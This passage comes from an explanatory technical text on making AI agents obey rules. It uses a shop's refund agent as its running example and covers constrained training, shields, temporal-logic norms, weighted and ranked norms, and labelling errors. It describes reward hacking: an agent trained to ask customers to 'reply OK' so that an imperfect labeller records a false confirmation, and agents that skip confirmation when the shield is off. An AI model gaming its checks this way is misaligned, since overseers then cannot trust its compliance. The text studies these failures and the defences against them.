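The best choice is always to skip the question if λ is below 0.1 and never to skip it if λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every value of q is worth 0.905. The multiplier that fits the constraint is therefore 0.1, the same as the penalty threshold for the reward machine.

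A fixed penalty requires the designer to know this threshold in advance, whereas the Lagrangian method finds it during training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual procedure, in which the multiplier λ rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. If customers become slower to confirm and the shortcut becomes more valuable, further training raises λ to match.

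Suppose training adds 0.01 × (cost − 0.05) to λ after each round, starting from zero, and the agent always switches immediately to the best policy for the current λ. It skips the question every time for the first 11 rounds, until λ reaches 0.1045. Then it always asks, and λ falls by 0.0005 per round until it is below 0.1 and the agent skips again. In the long run, the agent skips the question in one round out of 20, which averages 5%, but in any single round its policy either always skips or always asks, so if training stops in a round when it skips, the shop gets an agent that never asks.

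A neural network changes more gradually, so the swings are usually less extreme, but the multiplier can still overshoot. A shop should therefore measure the final agent's violation rate instead of relying on the average during training.

If the limit is set to zero, the multiplier rises with every violation and never falls. This gives a strict rule if the labelling function is perfect. But if the function misses some genuine confirmations, as in the earlier example, only an agent that refunds nobody has zero measured violations, and training pushes towards that behaviour.

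### Turning a temporal rule into a cost

For the confirmation rule, the designer can run the rule's automaton alongside the agent, as with a reward machine, and assign a cost of 1 to the step that enters Violated. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability that a run breaks the rule. For the receipt rule, the designer assigns a cost of 1 at the end of the run if the automaton is still in Receipt Due. Constrained training can therefore handle rules about what must eventually happen, as long as runs end.

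The way costs are counted affects what the limit permits. Many algorithms discount costs in the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 20 adds only about 0.12 to the total cost, so if all violations came that late, a limit of 0.05 would permit them in about 41% of conversations. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every unconfirmed refund, the limit applies to the average number of violations per conversation, so one conversation in 1,000 with 50 unconfirmed refunds would use up the whole limit of 0.05.

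### Constraints in language-model training

Researchers have recently applied constrained training to language models. *CAPO* (2026) trains one model to rewrite an agent's system prompt, the standing text that tells the agent how to behave. The agent is a second model with fixed weights, which carries out tasks using that prompt. The rewriter's reward is the agent's success rate minus two penalties, one for unnecessary tool calls and one for requests for a human employee. Each penalty is a multiplier times the amount by which the agent exceeds a target rate.

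Both multipliers start at 1, change with the observed excess over the targets, and can't go above 10. At that cap, exceeding a target by one percentage point counts as much as losing ten percentage points of success, and the multiplier acts like a fixed penalty. *CAPO* also describes a comparison method that trains the task agent directly with fixed multipliers.

The two costs are rates, so they don't depend on the order of events. But the same reward could use the cost from the confirmation automaton, with a target of 5% for the share of conversations that contain an unconfirmed refund.

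When training scores each run against its group, adjusting the multiplier λ may not change the strength of the training signal. Suppose all eight runs in a group issue the correct refund, but four skip confirmation. If the designer subtracts λ from the reward of those four and then standardises the scores, they get −1 and the other four get +1, whether λ is 0.001 or 10.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots from images and instructions, avoids this by standardising rewards and costs separately before combining them with the multiplier. In the group of eight, the rewards are all equal and contribute nothing, while the costs contribute in proportion to the multiplier, so the push towards asking grows with the multiplier.

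### Every run or the average

A shield's guarantee covers every run in an environment that fits its model, including training runs, regardless of how common each kind of customer is. A constrained agent's guarantee is about an average, so it holds only for the mix of customers the designer measured. For example, if the share of slow customers rises from 10% to 20% during a busy season, the agent that skips the question with half of them will see its violation rate rise from 5% to 10%, although the agent has not changed.

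The constrained approach needs less knowledge in advance. It requires a way to recognise violations in finished runs, while a shield must identify dangerous actions before the agent takes them. This matters little for the confirmation rule, because the dangerous action is the refund call itself and a simple check before the call is enough. It matters much more for the hold rule, because a shield would need a description of how the tool fails. Constrained training would instead record how often accounts stayed frozen and teach the agent to place fewer holds, although some accounts would stay frozen while it learned.

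### After the shield is gone

A constrained agent learns to follow the rule as far as the limit requires, and its policy keeps this behavior after training, while a shielded agent may learn nothing about the rule. Suppose a post-posed shield replaces each unconfirmed refund with a question to the customer, and training credits the resulting reward to the action the agent originally chose. Trying to refund at once then earns 0.9, the same as asking, so the agent has no reason to prefer asking and may issue every refund unconfirmed without the shield.

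Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for each action that the shield replaces. Punishment gives the agent a reason to avoid such actions but doesn't guarantee that it will, so they conclude that the shield must stay on after training whether or not the agent was punished.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this with *Snake*. They trained four versions of an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off the other snake. One trained without a shield and one with an ordinary shield. The other two trained with shields, one strict and one lenient, that also gave a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

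| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The training method made little difference when the shield was on. When it was off, the agent that had trained without a shield did best, because only that agent had experienced collisions during training. Penalties for blocked actions helped, but the agents that received them still did worse than the one trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalties were hard to learn from because a blocked action was often several moves away from the collision it might have caused.

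These results come from one game with small neural networks, and a language model that can read the shop's rules may behave differently. Still, the first row suggests a sensible approach when an agent trains with simulated customers, where violations harm nobody. The shop can let the agent make mistakes and penalize them during training, then add the shield before the agent talks to real customers. If the shield later fails or someone switches it off, the agent has at least learned that failing to ask leads to a penalty.

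## Exceptions, conflicting duties and duties that follow a violation

Shields and penalties are ways to keep an agent from breaking a rule. A shop also needs rules for what the agent should do after it has broken one. For example, if the refund agent has paid out without asking, the shop might require it to tell the customer at once and offer to reverse the payment. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only once another duty has been violated.

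Rules also have exceptions. The shop may want to refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle, even those who haven't confirmed. Duties can conflict too, as when the shop promises to pay valid refunds the same day, but large ones need a manager's approval and the manager is away.

Exceptions, conflicting duties and duties that follow a violation distinguish norms from constraints. A run that breaks a constraint is unacceptable, whereas a norm describes what ought to happen. Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) call norms ideals that can by nature be violated, and note that an agent may break one now to avoid a more serious violation later. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, writes that someone can make up for a violation, in which case the law may still treat the outcome as legal, though less than ideal.

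### Can LTL express an obligation?

LTL seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, according to *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), but researchers still disagree about whether it suits them. Governatori's argument against it uses a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
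2. Someone who has collected it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect that information, so it broke section 3 by collecting the medical information, and nothing excuses that breach. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

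To write the act in LTL, he needs a formula for permission. He writes a prohibition on A as G¬A, "A never happens". Logicians typically define permission as the absence of a prohibition, which gives ¬G¬A. This is equivalent to FA, "A eventually happens", but having permission to collect data doesn't mean that one will ever collect it.

Part of section 3 then becomes G¬A → G¬D, which means that if the organisation never collects personal information (A), it never collects medical information (D). In the example, the organisation does collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true. The other formulas are also true, so the illegal run counts as compliant.

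Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in translating "permitted" as "eventually". They describe the runs that break the act instead. With C for a court order and B for the destruction of the data, a run violates the act exactly when

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))).

The formula is true of a run if, at some step without a court order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it afterwards. Two more formulas divide the remaining runs into fully compliant ones and weakly compliant ones, in which the organisation made up for every breach. The formulas now classify the example as a violation.

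In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) prove that no LTL formula can represent the statement "p is obligatory" itself. Suppose a formula did, and was true on exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. Its negation would represent "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Every trace complies with a permission, because a permission can't be violated, so the negation would be true on every trace. The formula and its negation would then both be true on any trace that complies with the obligation, which is impossible.

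LTL can still describe which traces comply, and that is what a designer needs for monitoring or training. Governatori anticipated this reply and accepts that his example rules out only one way of using LTL. But he objects that people must work out which norms apply when, and which traces break them, before they can write such formulas. A lawyer can do this quickly for three sections, but it is most of the work when there are hundreds of rules that refer to one another.

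### After the first lapse

Even a correct formula for compliance can be useless to an agent after a violation. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example with two driving rules. In a simplified version, a self-driving car must stay at least 10 metres from the car ahead, and it must slow down if the gap gets shorter than that. Let *close* be true when the gap is too short and *slow* when the car slows down. As one formula, the rules are

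G¬close ∧ G(close → slow).

If the first half is true, the gap is never too short, so the second half is vacuously true. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G¬close, and the duty to slow down adds nothing to it. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that contrary-to-duty obligations generally add nothing when a formula requires full compliance.

If another driver cuts in, the formula is false for the rest of the trip, whatever the car does. An agent that maximises the chance of satisfying the formula therefore gains nothing by slowing down instead of tailgating.

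Keeping only the second half, G(close → slow), doesn't work either, because the car could then close in on others repeatedly as long as it slowed down each time. Philosophers discuss a starker pair of rules, "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". An agent with only the second rule could kill any number of people without breaking it, as long as it killed them gently.

Giving each duty its own penalty keeps both duties in force. Suppose the gap stays too short for exactly one step, whatever the car does, and slowing down reduces the travel reward by 1 point.

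| Penalties | Total if the car slows down | Total if it keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the single formula is already false) | −1 | 0 |
| 2 for the short gap | −3 | −2 |
| 2 for the short gap, 3 for not slowing down | −3 | −5 |

Slowing down is better only in the last row. The second penalty has to exceed 1, which is what the car loses by slowing down, just as the penalty in a reward machine has to exceed the gain from the shortcut. The first penalty gives the car a reason to keep its distance in the first place.

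### Penalties for violations

Restraining bolts already attach a separate reward to each formula, but they reward compliance, so the refund agent could gain reward by keeping the customer talking forever. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports the same problem in experiments with conditional duties, where agents got stuck in cycles.

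A narrow range of bonuses worked for the refund agent, but Neufeld and colleagues show that such a range may not exist. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each it delivers to a market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant gets a bonus r for every step at which the rule remains unbroken. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant does better by taking the wood unless r exceeds 103.1. But once r exceeds 60, it does better still by staying in an area full of bandits, failing to escape 15 times and never reaching the market. No bonus therefore makes the merchant both obey the rule and deliver resources to the market.

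Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, uses formulas that describe violations and subtracts reward when a formula becomes true. It follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations as rules whose violation brings a sanction. The table shows their formulas applied to the refund agent.

| Kind of norm | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional duty | A large refund needs a manager's approval. | F(large_refund ∧ ¬approved) |
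| Duty to maintain something | From a complaint until its resolution, the account stays open. | F(complaint ∧ (¬resolved U ¬open)) |
| Duty with a deadline | After a refund, the agent sends a receipt before it closes the chat. | F(refund ∧ (¬receipt U close)) |
| Permission as an exception | The agent may refund recalled goods without confirmation. | F(refund ∧ ¬confirmed ∧ recalled) |

The first three formulas each bring a penalty. The fourth brings a reward equal to the penalty for an unconfirmed refund, so the two cancel out. If the reward were larger, the agent would gain reward by not asking customers with recalled goods for confirmation.

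A formula that begins with F stays true once it has become true, so by itself it can't register a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after a violation. It returns to its starting state if the violation was of a conditional duty or a deadline, and to the state it was in just before the violation if the duty was to maintain something, because that duty is still in force.

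They tested this on a larger map, where bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, which always fails. Two "pacifist" norms require it to stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5) and to hand over its goods if attacked (penalty 120). The merchant had to cross one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided a second one, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it had already violated the first norm.

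Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had earlier written similar norms as single LTL formulas and worked out the best paths by hand. The formula for full compliance kept the merchant at home, because the only way out led through a dangerous area. The formula for weak compliance allowed it to go through both areas. So separate penalties help in this game, but the map is small, and the researchers found the penalty sizes by trial and error.

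### Ranked norms

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute the penalties instead. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent keeps a separate value estimate for each of several goals. Each norm is a goal, and its value depends on the expected number of violations, with later violations discounted.

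In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms. The agent should first minimise violations of the top norm. Among the policies that do this equally well, it should minimise violations of the second norm, and so on down the list, with its ordinary task reward considered last.

To train the agent, the designer still has to turn the ranking into penalties. An algorithm computes the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of penalties. A linear program then finds the penalties with the smallest sum that make the desired policy beat all the others.

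The paper proves two main results. Without a ranking of the norms, a single policy can minimise the discounted violations of every norm at once if every state offers an action that is optimal for all the norms. The refund agent with the absent manager fails this condition because paying today breaks one norm and waiting breaks the other. With a ranking, a policy that respects it always exists, even when this condition fails, and any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties respects the ranking.

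This guarantee applies to an optimal policy, which the agent may not have reached when training stops. Discounting also means that, with a factor of 0.9, an agent that follows the theorem exactly would choose two violations ten steps from now over one immediate violation.

The case studies used the merchant game again:

- In the first, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding dangerous areas. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, giving up some resources.
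- In the second, the pacifist norms produced the same behaviour as before, with computed penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 in place of 5 and 120.
- In the third, a rule banned taking wood, but after 15 steps the merchant was allowed to take some if it had none. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban. Because each norm has its own value estimate, the designer can switch a norm on or off without training the agent again.

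In the first study, the highest-priority norm had a penalty of 15.5 and the lower-priority one had a penalty of 57.5, so the size of a penalty doesn't show how important a norm is. Presumably the merchant's earnings at the market already gave it a strong reason to go there, whereas avoiding the second dangerous area meant giving up resources.

Computing those two penalties took about two and a half hours, and the set of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. The method also stores a value for each action in each state, which is impossible for an agent whose state is a whole conversation. Neufeld and colleagues say that extending the method to neural networks is a major step still to be taken.

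### Weighted norms

A designer can also give each norm a weight and let the agent trade norms off. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, noted that when an agent cannot obey all its norms, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all, so the agent cannot use this probability to choose between policies. In their method, the agent can suspend a norm for one step and incur a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The norm's automaton stays in its current state during that step, so a lapse doesn't make the formula permanently false. The agent minimises the total discounted penalty.

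They tested it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with a discount factor of 0.99 and four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), let no human get injured (40,000) and don't talk to people who are speaking (5).

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, far less than the 200 for damage, so it waits. In another, it finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone. A person has a 12.5% chance of entering the room at each step, so the penalty for leaving the glass for even one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, despite the damage to itself.

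In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. The interruption has an expected penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 104 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is. But with a discount factor of 0.999, leaving the glass would add 1,000, and the robot would damage itself instead. The robot's choice therefore depends on the discount factor, which is usually used to keep sums finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

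Weights and rankings also treat small risks differently. Suppose the glass had only a 0.1% chance of injuring someone. With the weights above, the penalty is about 40 for this risk and 100 for the dirty floor, so the robot would leave the glass rather than damage itself. If human safety ranked first, the robot would clean up the glass however small the risk. Similarly, a refund agent that ranked consent above speed would delay a thousand customers to prevent one unconfirmed refund. Most shops would probably prefer to use weights for most of their rules and a strict ranking for the few that should override everything else.

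Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the agent knows all the transition probabilities. The computing time of their method grows exponentially with the number of norms. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) call this line of work feasible only in small domains.

### A separate program for reasoning about norms

Deontic logics have operators for obligation and permission. In a defeasible deontic logic, a rule can hold by default but be overridden by an exception or a stronger rule. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni describe a normative supervisor that uses such a logic. At each step, it passes the norms and the current state to a theorem prover, which derives what the agent ought to do. The supervisor then removes every action that would immediately violate a norm, or keeps the least bad actions if none complies. Under pacifist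 norms, their merchant agent handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second, as intended.

The supervisor can also use definitions stating that one thing counts as another. A shop could state once that issuing a gift card counts as issuing a refund, and its refund rules would then cover gift cards too.

However, running a theorem prover while the agent works takes time, and the supervisor doesn't look ahead as a shield does. If the agent promises a customer a large refund by the evening and then learns that the manager is away, the supervisor can only choose the less serious violation.

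The same researchers also used the prover before training to generate LTL formulas. Their program checks every combination of atomic propositions for norm violations and writes a formula that forbids the violating combinations. This partly answers Governatori's objection, because a program now does the reasoning about exceptions and priorities. But 20 propositions have about a million combinations, and contrary-to-duty obligations are still lost because the single resulting formula requires full compliance.

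### What the designer still has to decide

Some norms, such as "pay refunds within a reasonable time", contain a standard rather than a definite condition. A violation formula for this norm needs a proposition like *unreasonable_delay*, and none of these logics determines when it is true. The shop could replace the standard with a limit of five days. The agent would then violate the rule if a bank failure delayed the payment until the sixth day, but comply if it made a customer who urgently needs the money wait five days. The shop can add exceptions for the cases it foresees, but people use words like "reasonable" largely because they can't foresee every case.

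The designer also has to set the priorities. Ordered restraining bolts compute penalties from a given ranking, and Kasenberg and Scheutz simply assigned a weight of 40,000 to human safety. Scheutz and Little mention a method for inferring the weights from the behaviour of a teacher who follows the norms, but the priorities then depend on the choice of teacher. If the shop's staff tend to skip the confirmation question when the queue is long, an agent that learns its weights from them will put speed above consent.

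## Connecting formal symbols to real events

Once the shop has settled its rules and their priorities, it still needs a labelling function to determine from real conversations when each proposition is true. Suppose a shield provably blocks every refund that comes before *confirm*. The proof is about the traces of propositions that the labelling function produces. If the function marks *confirm* as true when a customer writes "yes, I'm still here", the shield allows the refund. The proof is still correct, but it shows only that no refund comes before the labelling function has marked *confirm* as true.

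An unconfirmed refund can therefore get through either because the formula does not express what its author meant, or because the formula is right but the labelling function mislabels the conversation.

### Three ways to detect a confirmation

The shop could detect confirmations with a button, a text pattern or a language model. Each of these labellers can miss a real confirmation or report one that didn't happen.

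| Labeller | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Button labelled "Confirm" | The customer clicks to get rid of the box, without reading the amount. | The customer ignores the button and types "yes, go ahead". |
| Search for "yes" or "confirm" | "Yes, I got your message, but how much will I get back?" | "Sure, go for it." |
| Language model that reads the chat | "That sounds about right", about the agent's summary of the damage | "Fine, if that's all you can do." |

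Software records a click exactly, so the button is the most reliable of the three. However, if the shop uses "confirmed" to mean that the customer understood the amount, a careless click is an error that no record of clicks can reveal. The text pattern is crude, but a programmer can always find out why it accepted a message. The language model handles wording that nobody foresaw, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

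Even rare errors add up over a long conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that the labeller has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each message that is not a confirmation, independently of the others. The automaton for the confirmation rule moves to Cleared at the first acceptance and stays there, so the chance that it is wrongly in Cleared after n such messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% after 5 messages, 18% after 20 and nearly 40% after 50.

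Missed confirmations do less damage because the agent can ask again. If the labeller misses 5% of them (also an invented figure) and its errors are independent, it misses two in a row only once in 400 conversations. But real errors are rarely independent, so a customer who agrees in an unusual way may have to confirm many times.

### Formulas that miss the author's meaning

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2023), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people read and write LTL. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one round of talk-aloud interviews with researchers and learners. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions and matched formulas with traces. The study found several misconceptions, so a shop can't assume its rule is right because someone trained in logic wrote it.

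Language models can now turn English sentences into temporal logic, a process researchers usually split into three steps. *GinSign* (2025) illustrates them with the sentence "Eventually pick up the package from room A." Lifting replaces the phrase about the package with a placeholder, which gives "Eventually prop1". Translation turns this into F prop1. Grounding then matches prop1 with an entry in the system's own vocabulary, pick_up(package1, roomA). Grounding only finds the right name, and a labeller still has to detect when the robot has picked up the package.

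Reported accuracies vary widely, partly because many tests skip some of these steps. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that published systems often score above 90% when someone has already identified the propositions in each sentence. One well-known system, nl2spec by Cosler and co-authors, expects a dictionary that links phrases to propositions and lets a person correct the result.

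English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench, a test that covers every step. They filled 43 sentence patterns, 36 of them from nl2spec, with actions and objects from a warehouse, a rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. For example, a translator has to map "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" to search(wine_glass). Existing systems were accurate at lifting and translation but did poorly at grounding.

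The test also shows that English sentences can leave part of a rule unstated. One sentence has the form "If A holds and B holds next, then C holds in the step after that". Its reference formula begins with "always", but the sentence doesn't include that word. A shop that writes "if the customer confirms, issue the refund" also leaves out "always".

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much lower figures on a test that includes grounding. Its system produced a well-formed formula for 93.7% of sentences, but only 27.8% of its outputs were equivalent to the correct formula. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, scored about 15% on equivalence with five examples in the prompt. Automatic checks catch few of these errors: 86.2% of the system's outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, so at least 58% passed all three checks without being equivalent to the correct formula. Dantas and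 colleagues warn that when the formula is wrong, a verifier can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

Newer models seem to do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes their accuracy as already practically significant when they are given only a few examples in the prompt and no special training. But Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

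Timing is a common source of mistakes. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o was given no examples and correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of its formulas required an output at the moment the system entered a mode, although the requirement allowed a delay. The same mistake would turn "when the customer confirms, the agent issues the refund" into G(confirm → refund), which requires the refund in the same step as the confirmation. The shop intends G(confirm → F refund), which allows the refund to come later.

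In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues tested how well several models translate English into temporal logic, using 1,475 formulas. The models failed more often when the formula had more deeply nested temporal operators, a larger syntax tree or a larger automaton. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. A short rule with an "until" inside an "after" therefore deserves more checking than a long list of prohibitions.

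Some sentences have no correct translation. *LTLGuard* (2026) quotes a requirement from nl2spec's hard test set: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers couldn't work out what it meant, even with the reference formula.

### Asking about example traces

People may find it easier to judge what a rule allows than to read its formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method in which the user only judges example traces and, optionally, answers questions in plain language. The program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size and keeps those that match the user's judgements so far. It takes one of these as its current guess, compares it with another, and looks for a trace that only one of the two accepts. If it finds one, it asks the user whether that trace is acceptable,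 and either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the second one without asking.

Suppose the current guess for the confirmation rule is ¬refund U confirm and the rival is ¬refund W confirm. If the customer never confirms and the agent never refunds, the first formula rejects the run and the second allows it. By accepting that run, the shop would rule out the ordinary until (U), even if nobody there knows how the two operators differ. A run with one confirmation and two refunds would then distinguish the loose rule from the stricter one.

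Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas with a simulated author who made no mistakes. When the program compared its guess with every rival formula, it found a formula equivalent to the right one in every run. It needed an average of 16.2 judgements when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in four simulated environments. When it compared only three rivals at a time, it often stopped too early. In the environments, it then succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the order of the rivals.

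Random testing was a poor substitute because the wrong formulas differed from the right ones only in situations that random behaviour rarely produces. Of the 135 wrong formulas that the quicker version produced in the environments, 60 random test runs exposed only 3, and 300 exposed 21.

The author can also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of judgements by up to 16%. But when the program used incorrect hints to exclude candidates, it found the right formula in only 54 to 74% of runs, even though it compared all the remaining candidates. Using hints only to decide which candidates to try first avoided this problem.

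The method has not yet been tested with real people, who will sometimes misjudge a trace. It also needs a lot of memory for longer rules. With a size limit of nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. The largest formulas in the tests had seven symbols, counting a negated proposition as one. The stricter confirmation rule has 11, even if weak until and weak next each count as a single operator.

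### Right formulas with wrong labels

The traces in this method are lists of propositions, so an author who approves "confirm, then refund" has not checked how the system recognises a confirmation. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, tested both parts of the problem in simulated worlds. They used Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, to write reward machines from task descriptions and to label the propositions.

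It was much better at writing the machines. When it was given the correct propositions and told to split each task into independent parts, it produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in all 120 attempts. When it also had to invent the propositions, it succeeded in 114.

Its labels were less consistently accurate. In a simple grid world, 99.6% were correct. In a scene with a robot arm, it correctly judged whether a cube was in the drawer in 99.3% of images, but whether the drawer was open in only 74.6%, and whether the window was fully open in only 59%. The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so a labeller that always answered "no" would have been right more often, in 63.9% of them.

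Parac and Ardon measured the effect of such errors by flipping each correct label in the grid world with a fixed probability. They flipped labels at the same rate in training and testing, but judged success by the true events. The table gives the results for a task in which the agent had to visit six objects in an order determined by their colours.

| Labels flipped | Runs in which the machine entered a wrong state | Success, trusting each label | Success, tracking probabilities |
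|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

The agents in the third column assumed that every label was correct. Those in the last column had a belief, which is a probability for each state the machine might be in. The belief accounts for how often the labeller errs and which labels can occur together. For instance, every object in the grid has a colour and a shape, so "red" without a shape is probably a mistake.

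For the refund agent, suppose, again with invented figures, that one message in ten is a confirmation, and that the labeller accepts 90% of confirmations and 5% of other messages. After one accepted message, the probability of a genuine confirmation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. Parac and Ardon base the reward on its expected value under the belief, so a refund at this point would earn 1 − p/3, where p is the penalty for an unconfirmed refund. If one more question would establish whether the customer had confirmed, asking it is worth 0.9, so the penalty has to exceed 0.3 to make the agent ask, compared with 0.1 when the labels were certain. The designer therefore needs a larger penalty when the labels are uncertain.

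Belief tracking also requires error rates, which someone has to measure on correctly labelled examples. When 5% of labels were flipped, agents that assumed a rate of 10% learned nothing useful, while those that assumed 2.5% did as well as those that assumed the correct 5%. When agents lacked information about which labels can occur together, their success on this task fell to zero at a flip rate of 2%.

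On the robot task that required closing the drawer and the window, the agent with a belief succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 97% for an agent with perfect labels. But a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same faulty labels, so the labeller's accuracy alone does not determine how well the agent performs.

### Rewarding whatever the labeller accepts

The agent cannot cause randomly flipped labels, but its actions can cause some of a learned labeller's errors, and training rewards it for causing the ones in its favour.

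Suppose the refund agent asks, "Could you reply OK so I know you're still there?" Nearly every customer does, and the labeller records "OK" as a confirmation. Asking customers to confirm the refund was worth 0.72 when one in five left the chat. The misleading question is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 if 99% of customers answer it, so training favours it. A larger penalty for unconfirmed refunds doesn't change this, because the labeller records no violation.

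Measuring the labeller's error rate beforehand doesn't prevent this. If the untrained agent never asked such a question, the test conversations contain none, and the labeller may look almost perfect. After training, the labeller could be wrong in most conversations, and a belief based on the old error rate would then be wrong too.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between measured and true reward in a simulated robot world with drawers and boxes. One comparison agent, trained using a model that had learned to predict rewards for whole tasks, earned a high reward according to that model but almost none according to the true labels.

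The paper's own method, which learned a separate label for each proposition and used a reward machine to combine them, was the only one that consistently learned successful behaviour. In one task, the robot had to pick up three boxes in order, although no recording in its training data showed it handling more than one. So agents don't always make use of learned labels, and labelling simple propositions separately seems to help. But the result may not carry over to customer service, where the agent writes half of the text that the labeller reads.

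Dewidar and Umili avoid this incentive because their rewards come from the environment, not from the learned labels. But a shop that had such rewards could already recognise every unconfirmed refund, so it would have little need for a learned labeller.

### What better labels cost

The most reliable remedy is to change the interface so that software can record the event directly. A button could read "Refund 80 dollars to the card ending in 1234", and the refund tool could accept only that amount and that card. The extra step will annoy some customers and drive others away. A button also cannot show whether a delay was unreasonable, let alone what the agent believed or intended.

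Staff can check a sample of labels by hand. To be 95% confident that the labeller wrongly accepts fewer than one in 1,000 messages that are not confirmations, they need to check about 3,000 such messages and find no wrong acceptances. They have to repeat the check as training changes the agent's behaviour. Conversations with unusually high rewards are a good place to look for exploited errors, but a sample chosen that way doesn't give the overall error rate.

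Another option is to require two labellers to agree. If each wrongly accepts 2% of messages and misses 5% of confirmations, and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly accepts 0.04% but misses nearly 10%, so customers have to repeat themselves more often. If both labellers are language models, they may also make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

The shop can instead keep the second labeller out of training and use it only to check the results. If the training labeller labels more and more runs as compliant while the second does not, the agent has probably learned to exploit the training labeller. The drawback is that the agent can't learn from the second labeller. The check also weakens if developers keep choosing the version of the agent that the second labeller rates highest, because this selects for that labeller's errors as well.

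Finally, the rule's author could judge whole transcripts instead of lists of propositions. The list "confirm, refund" looks fine, but the transcript might show that the labeller recorded "confirm" when the customer was only saying they were still there. Transcripts take longer to read, and when the author rejects one, someone still has to find out whether the formula or the labeller was wrong.

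## Temporal rules for language-model agents

Unlike a customer's "yes", a refund needs no interpretation, because the agent issues it through a tool call such as issue_refund(order=1234, amount=50), which software must read exactly to carry out.

Tool calls suit temporal rules for three reasons. They are discrete, so each call can count as one step of the trace. They are typed, so every argument has a name and a fixed kind of value, and a program can compare an amount with a limit. The system that runs the tools also logs each call and its result in order. That system can hold back a call until a program called a gate has checked it against written rules.

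### One refund call at the gate

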